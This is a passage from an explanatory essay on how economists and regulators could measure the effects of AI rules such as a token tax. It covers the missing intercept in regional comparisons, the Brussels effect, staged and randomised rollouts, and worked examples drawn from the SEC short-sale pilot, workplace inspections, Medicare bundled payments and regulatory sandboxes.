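P̄_t is the same for every region in a given period, so the time effect d_t absorbs it along with the effects of recessions and new AI models. If the country goes from having the rule nowhere to having it everywhere, both P_it and P̄_t rise from 0 to 1, and the outcome in each region changes by b + θ. The regression estimates only b and leaves out θ, the missing intercept, much as the common effect cancelled out in the comparison of bookkeepers with care workers.

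In the example of regions A and B, P̄ was 1/2 when only A had the rule. The 600 jobs that B gained equal θ/2, so θ is 1,200. A's loss of 1,000 equals b + 600, so b is −1,600. The regression would count B's 600 jobs as growth that would have happened without the rule. If both regions had the rule, each would change by b + θ, or −400 jobs. This matches the second row of the table, where the 600 jobs stay, because θP̄ in the equation grows in proportion to the number of regions covered. If those jobs would instead disappear when both regions had the rule, no single value of θ could describe both situations.

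The missing intercept can have either sign. If a national token tax raised unemployment, the Federal Reserve might cut interest rates, which it would be unlikely to do in response to a tax in one small state. The cut would support jobs in every state and make the national loss smaller than b suggests. The fall in investment that Michel predicts would instead make the national loss larger.

### From regional estimates to a national model

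Economists have worked on this problem most in studies of the fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each extra dollar of government spending. In a 2014 study, Nakamura and Steinsson used the fact that national military build-ups raise spending more in some US states than in others. With state and time fixed effects and annual data from 1966 to 2006, they estimated a multiplier of 1.43. This measures how much a state's output rises relative to other states', so it is an estimate of b.

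Researchers can use a regional estimate to inform a structural model, a set of equations for how households, firms and the central bank behave. They choose a model whose simulated regions reproduce the estimate, then use it to simulate a policy that covers the whole country. The accuracy of the result depends on whether the model correctly describes how regions affect one another. *Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) gives a simple example in which the local multiplier is exactly 1, but the national multiplier is between 0 and 1 because the central bank raises interest rates when national spending rises.

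Guren, McKay and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Learn From Cross-Regional Empirical Estimates in Macroeconomics?*, work in the other direction. They start with a regional estimate and try to recover how individual households or firms respond, so that this response can go into a national model. Suppose consumption in a city is C = αY + βH, where Y is the city's income and H is its housing wealth, and that income is Y = C + G, where G is government spending. Solving the two equations gives

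C = βH/(1 − α) + αG/(1 − α)

When house prices rise, residents spend more, which raises local incomes and leads to further spending. An extra dollar of housing wealth therefore increases the city's consumption by β/(1 − α), more than the direct response of β. An extra dollar of government spending increases local output by 1/(1 − α), the local fiscal multiplier. Dividing the consumption effect by this multiplier gives β. Guren and colleagues estimated that each extra dollar of housing wealth raises consumption by 3.3 cents. Dividing by a multiplier of 1.5, based on Nakamura and Steinsson's work, gives a direct response of 2.2 cents.

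Ramey (2020), in *Discussant comments on “What Do We Learn from Cross-Sectional Empirical Estimates”*, called the method clever but showed how much its result depends on the multiplier. Nakamura and Steinsson's own alternative method gave a multiplier of 2.48, which would reduce the direct response to 1.3 cents, but that multiplier fell to 0.75 once Ramey allowed for earlier spending and output. The housing estimate also used yearly changes, while the multiplier used two-year changes. When Ramey re-estimated the multiplier with yearly changes, it fell from 1.43 to 0.69, which would raise the response to 4.8 cents.

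Ramey also pointed out that economists can often estimate β directly from household data. One such study found a response of 4.7 cents among homeowners and none among renters, a difference that can't be seen in a city average. More broadly, she objected that there is no "applied micro free lunch", because researchers must make assumptions about the national economy to get a national effect, however good their regional data.

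Researchers could apply this approach to a token tax by measuring job losses in the states that use the most AI, subtracting the further losses at local shops and restaurants, and putting the result into a national model. But while economists can test their models against decades of military spending, they have no comparable history for an economy in which AI agents do much of the work. Two models could both reproduce the regional job losses and still differ on whether the tax reduced national employment.

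### Using government spending to fill the gap

*The Missing Intercept* (Wolf, 2020) proposes a method that doesn't require a complete model. It applies to policies that make households or firms spend more or less, such as a tax rebate. Researchers first compare households to estimate how much the rebate directly increases their spending. They then estimate how private spending responded in the past when the government bought more goods. Under certain conditions, the economy responds to an extra dollar of demand in the same way whoever spends it, so the second estimate provides the missing intercept.

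If a rebate directly increased consumption by $50 billion, for instance, the researcher would look at how private consumption changed when the government bought an extra $50 billion of goods. If private consumption fell by $10 billion because of higher prices and interest rates, the rebate's national effect on consumption would be $50 billion − $10 billion = $40 billion.

Wolf found that a short-lived increase in government spending financed by borrowing raised output about one for one and hardly changed private consumption. The missing intercept for a similar tax rebate was therefore close to zero, so comparing households gave roughly the right estimate of the rebate's national effect.

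The equivalence relies on three main assumptions: households and the government buy the same kind of goods, they borrow at the same interest rate, and the two policies have the same effect on how much people want to work. The method still worked well when Wolf tested it on simulated economies that broke some of these assumptions.

Wolf extended the result to business investment, so the method might help estimate what happens if a token tax leads firms to buy fewer servers. It would be much less useful for estimating how many people firms hire in place of AI, because that substitution changes how firms produce as well as how much they spend. The method also fails when firms react strategically to one another, as rival AI developers probably would under a safety rule. The first step has to compare households or firms, since a comparison of regions already includes some local feedback. Wolf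 dealt with regional comparisons in a separate note.

### Estimating regional and national effects together

Matthes and colleagues try to estimate the missing intercept from the regional data. Suppose we know that a national military build-up raises spending more in Virginia than in Wisconsin, and how much extra output each extra dollar brings to Virginia. If spending and output in Virginia both rise relative to Wisconsin in those proportions in a given year, a national build-up has probably occurred. By looking for the same pattern across all the states, the researchers estimate the unexpected change in national military spending each year. They can then measure how national output responds to those changes.

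Researchers have to assume that the underlying shocks to the economy are uncorrelated and that a few common factors explain most of the movement that states share. The regional estimates they start from also have to be valid, which requires that states receiving more military spending are not unusually sensitive to other national events.

The problem is hard even with forty years of data. Matthes and colleagues used a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible values and updates it with the data. Earlier research suggested a national multiplier of about 0.80, with a 90% range of 0.38 to 1.55. After they added the state data, the estimate was 0.91 with a range of 0.46 to 1.41, so they learned little about the multiplier from the data. The method did better in a second application, which estimated the effect of share prices on employment using quarterly data from more than 2,500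 counties.

Matthes and colleagues say that their method suits recurring shocks. A single national AI rule would provide only one shock. A token tax that changed often would provide more, but the states that used the most AI would also be the most sensitive to new AI models, which would violate the assumption about other national events.

### One model in many countries

A region's AI rule can also change products outside the region. A developer can train a model in California and sell access to it in Paris and Nairobi. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that the EU's AI Act covers American and Chinese developers if they make their models available in the EU. These developers may then apply the EU's requirements to their products everywhere, because one version is cheaper than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act*, describes this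 "Brussels effect" as companies voluntarily extending an EU rule "to govern their global operations".

The Brussels effect makes a successful rule look weak. Suppose an AI assistant would cause 100 incidents per million users in both Europe and the United States, and that an EU rule requires safeguards that prevent 20 of them. The developer can respond in several ways:

| Developer's response | Change in the EU | Change in the US | Measured difference |
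|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the safeguards only in the EU | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Adds them in the EU and weaker ones elsewhere | −20 | −15 | −5 |
| Adds the same safeguards everywhere | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| Doesn't release the assistant in the EU | −100 | 0 | −100 |

If the American change is a share w of the European change b, the measured difference is b − wb = (1 − w)b. When w is 1, the comparison shows no effect, even though the rule has made people safer on both continents.

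GDPR is a clear example that predates the AI Act. In May 2018 Microsoft announced that it would extend the law's main rights, such as the right to see and delete one's data, to its consumer customers worldwide. Comparing its European and American customers would miss much of what GDPR changed for them.

The evidence for the AI Act is less direct. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Of those that mentioned the Act in their public disclosures, 47% were headquartered outside the EU. The foundation calls this a Brussels effect that is visible but "not yet broad-based". However, a company based outside the EU must comply with the Act if it sells AI there, so mentioning the Act does not show that the Act changed anything for customers elsewhere. The 47% is also hard to interpret without knowing what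 share of all the companies in the data were based outside the EU.

The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American firms unhappy with EU digital laws redesigned only their EU-facing services or made special versions for Europe. This separation is useful to researchers because w is then close to zero.

The size of w probably depends on what a rule requires. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be extremely expensive, so a rule requiring tests for dangerous abilities would probably affect the model that everyone uses. Mia Hoffman of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TechTarget that the Act's protections would reach American consumers for this reason. A notice that tells users they are talking to a chatbot is much easier to show only in Europe. Comparing countries could therefore teach researchers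 more about the effect of such notices than about that of safety testing, even though safety testing may matter more.

Developers also have to decide whether to prepare their safety documents for one regulator or several. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks them to report how they test models and assess serious risks. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that the EU should make it easy for companies to reuse these reports in other jurisdictions. If the EU succeeds, regulators elsewhere will have better information, but countries without the EU's rules will become less useful as a control group.

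### Apple's assistant and the European iPhone

A developer that withholds a product creates the opposite problem. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would not offer Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, on iPhones in the EU when it launched the new version of its operating system. Mayo (2026), in *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU*, reported that Apple did this because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest technology platforms. The decision also covered iPads, but not Macs, Apple Watches or Vision Pro headsets, according to The News International's *Apple Blocks Siri AI on EU iPhones, Here's Why* (2026). Heute's *Apple-KI* (2026) reported that in October European iPhone and iPad users were still waiting and talks with the EU had stalled.

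Apple says the European Commission's interpretation of the law would require it to give rival assistants the same access to the iPhone as Siri AI has, including the ability to read messages and make purchases, without adequate safeguards. Apple also has a commercial interest in keeping rivals out.

AI rules may have had similar effects. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act*, writes that technology firms appear to have occasionally slowed or paused the release of AI features in Europe, at least partly because of the AI Act.

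In the last row of the table above, Europe avoids all 100 incidents because its residents can't use the assistant, but they also lose its benefits. The measured difference of −100 is a fair estimate of the EU rule's effect on incidents from that product in Europe, provided that people don't switch to another assistant. But it is a poor prediction of the effect of adopting the same rule in the United States. A company may be willing to give up European sales while it can still sell elsewhere. If all its main markets had the rule, it would have a much stronger reason to add the safeguards and release the product, and the effect might be closer to −20.

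Apple's decision does allow a more specific comparison, because EU residents can use Siri AI on a Mac but not on an iPhone. For an outcome such as the number of privacy complaints per million devices, a researcher could calculate

(change on EU iPhones − change on EU Macs) − (change on US iPhones − change on US Macs)

This would remove anything that affected all Apple devices in Europe equally, and any difference between iPhones and Macs that was the same on both continents. It would not work well if many Europeans used Siri AI on their Macs because they couldn't use it on their phones, since the Mac figures would also reflect Apple's decision. It would also measure only the effect of not having the assistant. To learn what happens when rival assistants get the access that the law requires, researchers need a phone on which Apple has provided that access.

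## Staged and randomised rollouts

Comparisons between places are weak partly because legislatures choose which places get a rule and when. A government can avoid this problem by applying its rule to firms or regions at different dates, in an order drawn by lot. All of them eventually come under the rule, but in the meantime those still waiting show what would have happened without it.

### Drawing the order by lot

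Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge design, because a chart of who is covered looks like a flight of steps. Here six regions come under an AI safety rule, two each year, in an order set by a lottery:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions A and D | No rule | Rule | Rule | Rule |
| Regions B and F | No rule | No rule | Rule | Rule |
| Regions C and E | No rule | No rule | No rule | Rule |

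Researchers then calculate a difference-in-differences, as they would for states that had chosen their own dates. The lottery gives them a reason to believe the parallel-trends assumption. If officials chose the order, they might start with the regions that had just had the most AI incidents, where numbers would probably have fallen anyway. With a lottery, the order doesn't depend on past incidents or anything else about the regions. A new generation of models that arrives in year 2 is no more likely to have a large effect in the early regions than in the late ones, so on average its effect cancels.

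The lottery also lets researchers test whether a result is due to chance. Six regions can join in pairs in 6!/(2! × 2! × 2!) = 90 different orders. If the rule had no effect anywhere, the incident figures would have been the same under all 90. Researchers can recalculate the estimate for each order, and if the order actually drawn gives the largest fall, the p-value is 1/90, or about 1%. With only two regions there are two possible orders, so the p-value can't be lower than 50%.

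A single draw can still put the two richest regions first by chance. Governments can make this less likely by grouping similar regions and drawing within each group.

Some problems remain even with a perfect lottery. Regions A and D have a comparison group for only two years, so a rule that takes four years to work would appear to do nothing. Regions C and E provide no estimate of their own, because no region is left to compare them with. A standard regression can also use early regions as controls for late ones, which is misleading when effects grow over time. Researchers should use only regions that are still waiting as controls.

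If firms in the waiting regions complied early, the rule's effect would also look smaller than it is. A government could reduce this bias by announcing each group's date at short notice, but firms need time to prepare.

### Employers, regions, sectors or developers

What to randomise depends on what the rule covers and how far its effects spread. Thousands of employers use AI, so a lottery among employers would give precise estimates. But employers compete for customers and staff, and many buy the same software, so a rule applied to some could also affect the others. A lottery among regions keeps more of that competition inside each unit, as the French trial of job-search help did with local job markets. Its estimates would be less precise, though, because there are fewer regions than employers and firms in the same region have good and bad years together.

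Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of employers in each region and ρ is the share of the variation between employers that comes from differences between regions. With 50 regions, 20 employers in each and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the 1,000 employers provide as much information as about 513 drawn individually. Studying 50,000 employers in the same 50 regions would raise that figure only to about 980, and adding more employers could never raise it above 1,000.

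Sectors are a poor choice for staging a rollout because they are few and differ so much. If hospitals and banks started a year before schools and shops, an unusual year for banking would distort the result.

Rules about training or testing the most capable models apply to the handful of companies that develop them. If three of six developers were chosen at random to start early, there would be 20 possible groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value would be 5%. The early three would also be at a disadvantage to the other three, which could release models without waiting for tests, so the trial could not measure the effect of a rule that covered all six.

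### Every third stock

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has run an experiment of this kind on a rule that had applied across the market for decades. A short seller sells borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. From 1938, the "uptick rule" allowed short sales of exchange-listed shares only if the last price change was an increase. This was meant to stop short sellers from driving prices down.

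In 2004 the SEC decided to suspend this rule, and a similar one on the Nasdaq market, for some shares. According to the SEC's *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions* (2007), its staff sorted the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, by market and trading volume, and picked every third one, starting with the second. A company's position in this sequence has no obvious connection with how its shares will perform, so the method approximates random selection. The pilot, known as Regulation SHO, was due to start in January 2005 but started in May because firms needed more time to adapt their systems.

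Over the first six months, short sales made up a larger share of trading in the exempt stocks, so the restrictions had been holding back some short sales. The total number of shares sold short and not yet bought back did not differ significantly. Prices of the exempt stocks varied slightly more within the day, but on average not from one day to the next. The staff also looked for sharp falls that quickly reversed, a possible sign of manipulation, and found no increase relative to sharp rises that reversed. The SEC ended the restrictions for all stocks in July 2007.

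The comparison was less clean than it looked. In *Potential pilot problems* (2019), Boehmer, Jones and Zhang divide the effect on an exempt stock into two parts. Let Y(1, ⅓) be the outcome for an exempt stock when a third of stocks are exempt, Y(0, ⅓) the outcome for a stock still under the rule at that time, and Y(0, 0) the outcome when every stock is under the rule. Then

Y(1, ⅓) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, ⅓) − Y(0, ⅓)] + [Y(0, ⅓) − Y(0, 0)]

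The first bracket is the difference between exempt and control stocks, which the pilot measured. The second is the pilot's effect on the control stocks, which the usual analysis assumes to be zero. Boehmer and colleagues found that in 2005 short sellers became more aggressive in exempt stocks and less aggressive in control stocks, apparently because they moved from control stocks to exempt ones. The difference between the groups therefore overstated the effect. When the SEC lifted the rule for the remaining stocks in 2007, short sellers became more aggressive even in stocks that had been exempt for two years, so this time the comparison understated the effect. They probably became more aggressive because they could now sell a whole portfolio short at once, which had been difficult while two-thirds of the index was under the rule.

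To estimate the second bracket, Boehmer and colleagues had to compare the control stocks before and after each change. They adjusted for market conditions and looked for earlier trends, but this comparison has no control group, and the financial crisis also began in the summer of 2007. The direction of the error in 2005 is still plausible. A token tax on a random third of AI suppliers would probably also move business to the other two-thirds.

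The experiment settled the policy only briefly. After the 2008 crash, politicians and several stock exchanges called for restrictions to return. In February 2010 the SEC adopted a new version that applies to a share after its price has fallen sharply (Congressional Research Service, *The Uptick Rule*). The commissioners were divided, and one objection was that another pilot would have been more reasonable (WilmerHale, *The Return of a Short Sale Price Test*).

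### 434 outcomes from one experiment

Good experiments on rules are rare, so researchers reuse them. More than 80 papers have used the SEC pilot to study topics it was not designed to test, such as corporate investment, workplace safety and how analysts round their forecasts. Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Reusing Natural Experiments*, counted 434 different outcomes, 219 of which the original papers had reported as statistically significant. Only about a tenth remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

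The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 434 tests, the threshold is about 0.01%, so an estimate has to be 3.86 times its standard error to count as significant, instead of the usual 1.96 times. For less heavily used experiments, Heath and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb of requiring 2.5 times the standard error after 5 earlier findings and 3 times after 20.

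Chance alone can't explain the 219 results. If the pilot had affected nothing, about 22 of the 434 tests would have been significant at the 5% level. Some of the other results may be real, and many of the outcomes are related, so a single chance difference between the groups could affect several of them. *The Road to False Positives*, a separate re-examination of studies of the pilot, suggests another explanation. It found that researchers' choices of sample and statistical model had produced significant results where other reasonable choices would not have, a problem that random assignment doesn't prevent.

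A strict threshold also rejects some real effects, so a finding that fails the correction may still be true. The results that passed the correction most convincingly were those most directly tied to the rule, such as the volume of short selling. A regulator planning an AI trial could reduce the problem by naming two or three main outcomes before the lottery and publishing exactly how it will analyse them. Other researchers could still use the data to look for unexpected effects and treat what they find as ideas to test elsewhere.

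### Workplace inspections

A regulator can randomise enforcement even when the rule already applies to everyone. California's workplace safety inspectors chose some of their visits to firms in high-injury industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected firms. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The study found no fall in employment, sales or firm survival.

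The US Department of Labor's review of the same title rates this evidence as only "moderate". The researchers did not have the list of firms from which the inspectors had drawn names, so they couldn't identify the firms that had been in the lottery but weren't selected. They had to build a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other characteristics, which made the study a careful matched comparison rather than a randomised experiment. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms on their list.

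The same three researchers later studied a federal inspection programme with complete lottery records for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the work, being selected by lottery for an inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over the year of selection and the next three (p = 0.07). Selection had no significant effect on jobs, sales or business survival.

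That 3% is the effect of being chosen, and inspectors reached only about 80% of the chosen workplaces. They also inspected 24% of the others at some point in the following three years. To estimate the effect of an inspection, researchers divide by the difference that the lottery made:

effect of an inspection = effect of being chosen / (share of chosen inspected − share of others inspected)

Ignoring the 24%, this gives 3%/0.80, or about 4%. Subtracting the 24% from the 80% gives 3%/0.56, or about 5%, although this is rough because the other workplaces were mostly inspected later. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, report a larger effect, with each inspection reducing serious injuries by 9% over five years. They also used the random inspections to work out where inspections help most, and concluded that the agency could have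 prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces differently.

These studies measure the added effect of an inspection when every workplace is already under the same safety law. They can't show how many injuries the law itself prevents, or how many uninspected employers fix hazards because they fear an inspection.

### Joint replacements in 67 cities

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, has tested a payment rule in some metropolitan areas. It used to pay separately for a hip or knee replacement and for the care that followed. From April 2016, it made hospitals in those areas responsible for the total cost of the operation and the next 90 days of care. Hospitals received a bonus if they kept costs below a target and could owe money if they did not.

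Officials sorted 171 metropolitan areas into eight groups by population and past costs, then selected 67 at random, giving areas with higher costs a greater chance of selection. Hospitals in the selected areas had to take part, and *The spillover effects of Medicare's comprehensive care for joint replacement (CJR) model* notes that this requirement was controversial. In 2018 the government made participation optional in 33 of these areas and kept it compulsory in the 34 with the highest past costs.

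Medicare's chief actuary reviewed the results when the government wanted to extend the scheme. *Certification of Comprehensive Care for Joint Replacement Expansion* (Spitalnic, 2026) reports that the scheme reduced spending in the compulsory areas by an estimated 3.4% per patient between late 2021 and 2023 (p = 0.12). But the 2018 decision had kept the scheme compulsory mostly in expensive areas, where there was more to save. When the actuary's office reweighted the hospitals to resemble the whole country, the estimate fell to 1.6% (p = 0.47).

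A p-value of 0.12 for an effect of 3.4% implies a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from a saving of 8% to an increase of 1%. Researchers usually aim for a statistical power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. This requires a true effect about 2.8 times the standard error (1.96 to reach statistical significance, plus 0.84 to do so four times out of five). For the Medicare trial, that is a change in spending of about 6%.

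Medical practice also changed during the trial. In 2016 Medicare covered hip and knee replacements only for patients admitted to hospital. By 2024, surgeons did 86% of knee replacements and 61% of hip replacements without admitting the patient. Spending per patient fell by 10.8% in the areas with the new rule and by 8.3% in the comparison areas. Researchers who only compared spending before and after the rule might have attributed the whole 10.8% fall to it.

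Randomising areas instead of patients probably also avoided an error. If Medicare had randomised patients within each hospital, the control patients might have received the new kind of care too, because hospitals tend to change how they treat all their patients. *Association of Mandatory Bundled Payments for Joint Replacement* investigates whether such changes extend to patients with private plans.

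CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, announced in July that most hospitals in the country will have to join an expanded scheme from January 2028. Spitalnic certified that this would not raise spending, partly because the new price targets would save Medicare about 0.6% even if hospitals changed nothing. The certification therefore doesn't depend on proof that the rule changes how hospitals behave, and any such change will be harder to study once the rule covers most hospitals.

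### Auditing employers in random order

An experiment based on inspections looks feasible for AI. Many proposals for AI oversight rely on audits, but an audit alone doesn't show whether the system, or the audit itself, has changed anything. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) classify audits, benchmarks, adversarial testing and impact assessments as methods that can't establish cause, because they have no control group. They recommend adding pilots and randomised trials.

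Under a law like New York's, which requires employers to check hiring software for racial and gender bias, a regulator with 2,000 such employers on its register could audit 1,000 in the first year and the rest in the second. It would group them by size and industry, randomise the audit order within each group, and keep the full list and the results of the draw. At the end of the first year, it would measure bias at all 2,000 employers in the same way. It should not use the audits for this, since half would not have had one.

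One established method is to send pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. Suppose employers respond to 20% of applications from one group and 17% from the other, a gap of 3 percentage points, and the true gap varies between employers with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 10 pairs per employer, the trial could reliably detect a reduction of about 2.2 points, nearly three-quarters of the gap. With 50 pairs it could detect a reduction of 1 point, but researchers would have to send 200,000 fictitious applications, which would waste employers' time.

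A cheaper test would be for the regulator to require every employer to run the same thousand pairs of applications through its tool and report the scores. This would measure the tool's bias very precisely, but not its effect on hiring, because recruiters can ignore a score. Ho and colleagues similarly note that a medical tool that identifies the right patients doesn't necessarily improve their health. A sensible trial would use the software test at every employer and send fictitious applications to as many employers as the regulator could afford.

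The trial would measure the effect of a first-year audit on employers that are already under the law and expect an audit within two years, not the effect of the law itself. If employers cleaned up their software as soon as the law passed, both groups would have improved before the lottery, so the audits might appear useless even though the law had worked well. The comparison would also end when the second group's audits began, so it couldn't show whether the improvement lasts.

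Shared suppliers are a more practical worry. If an audit finds a fault in a tool that 300 employers use, the supplier will probably fix it for all of them, including those still waiting. The measured effect would then be close to zero even though the audit had helped 300 employers. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* uses the federal inspection lottery to look for such effects in uninspected workplaces that share an owner with an inspected one or are near it. An AI regulator could similarly compare waiting employers whose supplier happened to have many customers in the first group with those whose supplier had few. But if ten suppliers dominate the market, this would effectively compare only ten companies.

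### Could fifty states reveal an effect on jobs?

An audit trial would provide little evidence about employment, since an audit is unlikely to change how many people a firm needs. The main question about a token tax is how it affects jobs, but a lottery among employers would mostly measure how business moves between taxed and untaxed firms. A lottery among states would capture more of the total effect, although some jobs would still move across state borders.

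If 25 states started a year before the other 25, the smallest effect that researchers could reliably detect would be

2.8 × s × √(1/25 + 1/25)

where s is the standard deviation of states' employment growth after allowing for everything that the researchers can predict. If s is 1 percentage point, the result is about 0.8 points. In a country with 158 million jobs, that is 1.25 million jobs. The threshold changes in proportion to s, so it would be 0.4 points if s were 0.5 and 1.6 points if s were 2. The Medicare trial is a warning against optimistic guesses about s.

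In the invented dispute between Casar and Michel, a trial with an s of 1 point would almost certainly detect Michel's loss of two million jobs (about 1.3%), but it would detect Casar's gain of one million (0.6%) only about 60% of the time.

A tax of 2% or 3% may be too small to produce an effect as large as either figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young American workers in exposed occupations had 19% fewer jobs than they would have had if they had kept up with their peers. If those workers make up 3% of all employees, a tax that reversed the whole shortfall would raise total employment by 0.7%, just below the threshold. A modest tax would surely reverse only part of the shortfall, and AI may not have caused all of it.

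A trial that is too small can also exaggerate the effects it detects. If the true effect were 0.3 points, the state trial would detect it less than one time in five. An estimate must exceed 0.55 points to be significant, so any significant estimate with the right sign would be at least 80% too high. To detect 0.3 points reliably, researchers would need about 350 regions whose employment varies as much as that of states. The United States has several hundred metropolitan areas, but their employment varies more than that of states, and people and firms move between them more easily.

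Researchers could instead study only the young workers in exposed occupations. A tax that reversed a quarter of their shortfall would raise their employment by about 6%. Even if employment in this group varied five times as much between states as total employment does, researchers could detect a change of 4% in the trial. But they would not learn whether other people had lost their jobs because of the tax.

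### Companies that apply to a sandbox

Governments already have regulatory sandboxes for AI, which they describe as experimental regulation. In a sandbox, companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, usually with some relief from the normal rules or penalties. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up AI sandboxes. Companies in them avoid administrative fines if they follow the regulator's guidance in good faith, but remain liable for harm to others. In May 2026 only one of the 27 states had a working sandbox, and the EU agreed to move the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*.

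Regulators can learn a lot from sandboxes about how a technology fails. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* describes a chatbot in a Singaporean testing programme that handled English questions safely but leaked confidential information when testers wrote in Mandarin. One case like this is enough to show that testing in a single language is inadequate. Spain has used its sandbox to write guidance on complying with the AI Act.

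Sandboxes make it hard to measure the effect of a rule, because companies apply to join and regulators choose among them. The best-known evidence comes from the sandbox for financial technology that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened in 2015. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that companies raised 15% more capital after entering, and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%, compared with similar companies outside. Researchers can match companies on age, size and sector, but not easily on product quality or the founders' ambition, which may have persuaded both the regulator to admit a company and investors to back it.

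Later work makes the result less certain. Thomas Hellmann and two colleagues re-examined the British data and found that the overall gain was no longer statistically significant once they allowed the sandbox's effects to vary. They also found that after a company entered the sandbox, other fast-growing companies in the same industry raised more money. If that is right, the sandbox affected the control group too, and comparing it with participants would understate the benefit. Capital raised also does not measure whether customers were any safer.

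Medicare's experience shows how much volunteers can differ from everyone else. Medicare ran voluntary versions of its bundled payments before and alongside the compulsory trial. The voluntary schemes reduced spending on joint replacements or orthopaedic care by an estimated 4.5% to 5.7%, compared with 3.4% in the compulsory areas and 1.6% after reweighting. The schemes differed in other ways, so self-selection may explain only part of the gap. But after one voluntary scheme replaced a pricing method that had produced large payouts, about a third of its participants left within a year and fewer than 10% remained by 2025, so an evaluation of those who stayed would have been a poor guide to hospitals in general.

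Regulators would learn much more from a sandbox if they chose among qualified applicants by lottery. If 90 companies qualified for 30 places, the regulator could pick 30 at random and track all 90. This would measure the sandbox's effect on companies that want to join one, though with so few companies it could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.6 standard deviations. It wouldn't measure the effect of the AI Act, because companies in the sandbox are supervised and protected from fines, so they don't face the same rule as their competitors.

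### Unequal treatment

The most obvious objection to randomised rules is that they treat similar people differently purely by chance. The OECD notes that regulatory experiments have to respect constitutional norms, including equal treatment. The US Constitution explicitly requires federal excises to be "uniform throughout the United States", so a token tax that began in 25 randomly chosen states would invite a legal challenge. The EU would have to change the law before the AI Act's duties could start on different dates in different countries.

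The legal scholars Michael Abramowicz, Ian Ayres and Yair Listokin argued in their 2011 article *Randomizing Law* that governments should test laws by random assignment, much as researchers test medicines. The comparison works when nobody knows whether a rule helps, because it is unfair either to withhold a rule that works or to impose an expensive, useless one on everybody. The argument is weaker when the likely harm is severe and one-sided. Few people would accept a lottery that let some developers skip tests for dangerous abilities so that researchers could measure the resulting harm.

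Unequal treatment is also sometimes unavoidable. A regulator with 20 auditors can't audit 2,000 employers at once, so it has to audit some first. Choosing them by lottery is at least as fair as going alphabetically or letting the auditors pick, and costs almost nothing extra. This is why randomised audits seem a more realistic start than randomised taxes.

### Temporary pilots and elections

Companies may respond differently to a pilot than to a permanent rule. The call centre, for example, would not hire people in response to a one-year tax. A staged rollout has an advantage here because the first group comes under a rule that is meant to be permanent. But if the government promises to cancel the rule after bad early results, companies have to guess whether it will last.

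Halberstadt (2026), in *Policy changes should be rolled out gradually*, proposes that governments apply a new policy to a random set of places and extend it only if it works. He compares legislation with software, which developers test and release gradually so that they can withdraw a faulty version. Of ten recent acts of the UK Parliament, he judged that three would suit this approach well, including laws on schools and policing. Five could be tested imperfectly or with extra complexity, one could not be tested, and the last concerned a single memorial. The five include a change to National Insurance, a British payroll tax, for which the location of the workplace would decide who pays. A token tax would probably belong in the same group, and would be even harder to tie to a location.

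Halberstadt thinks elections are the main reason governments won't use staged or randomised rollouts. Ministers want results before they leave office, and a policy that covers only part of the country is easier for the next government to reverse. Medicare's trial supports his concern. After less than two years, the government made it optional in half the areas. It chose that half by cost, so the remaining areas were no longer a fair sample of the country.

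Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin suggested "self-executing" experiments, in which lawmakers agree beforehand what policy will follow from each result. This would make unwelcome findings harder to ignore, although one legislature usually can't stop the next from changing the law. Such experiments also need a sensible threshold. If a token tax had to end unless a trial found a statistically significant rise in employment, a trial with 50 states would probably end the tax even if it added half a million jobs. In a milder version, Medicare officials can't expand a trial nationally until the chief actuary certifies that spending won't rise.

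### When the models change during the trial

AI models may change several times before a trial of a rule ends. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (Wani, 2026) raises this problem for the growing number of randomised trials of AI itself, and asks how they can produce lasting findings. Randomisation prevents new models from biasing the comparison, because both groups get them. But the result may only show the rule's effect on models that nobody uses any more.

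A staged rollout can show whether this is happening, since each new group gives a new estimate of the rule's effect. Suppose the rule appears to prevent 10 incidents per million people in the first group's first year, 8 in the second's and 4 in the third's, each compared with regions still waiting. Regions were ordered by lottery, so the groups should not differ systematically. If the fall from 10 to 4 is too large to be chance, either the rule works less well on newer models or the waiting regions have begun to comply early. Researchers could tell which by checking whether firms in the waiting regions were already complying.

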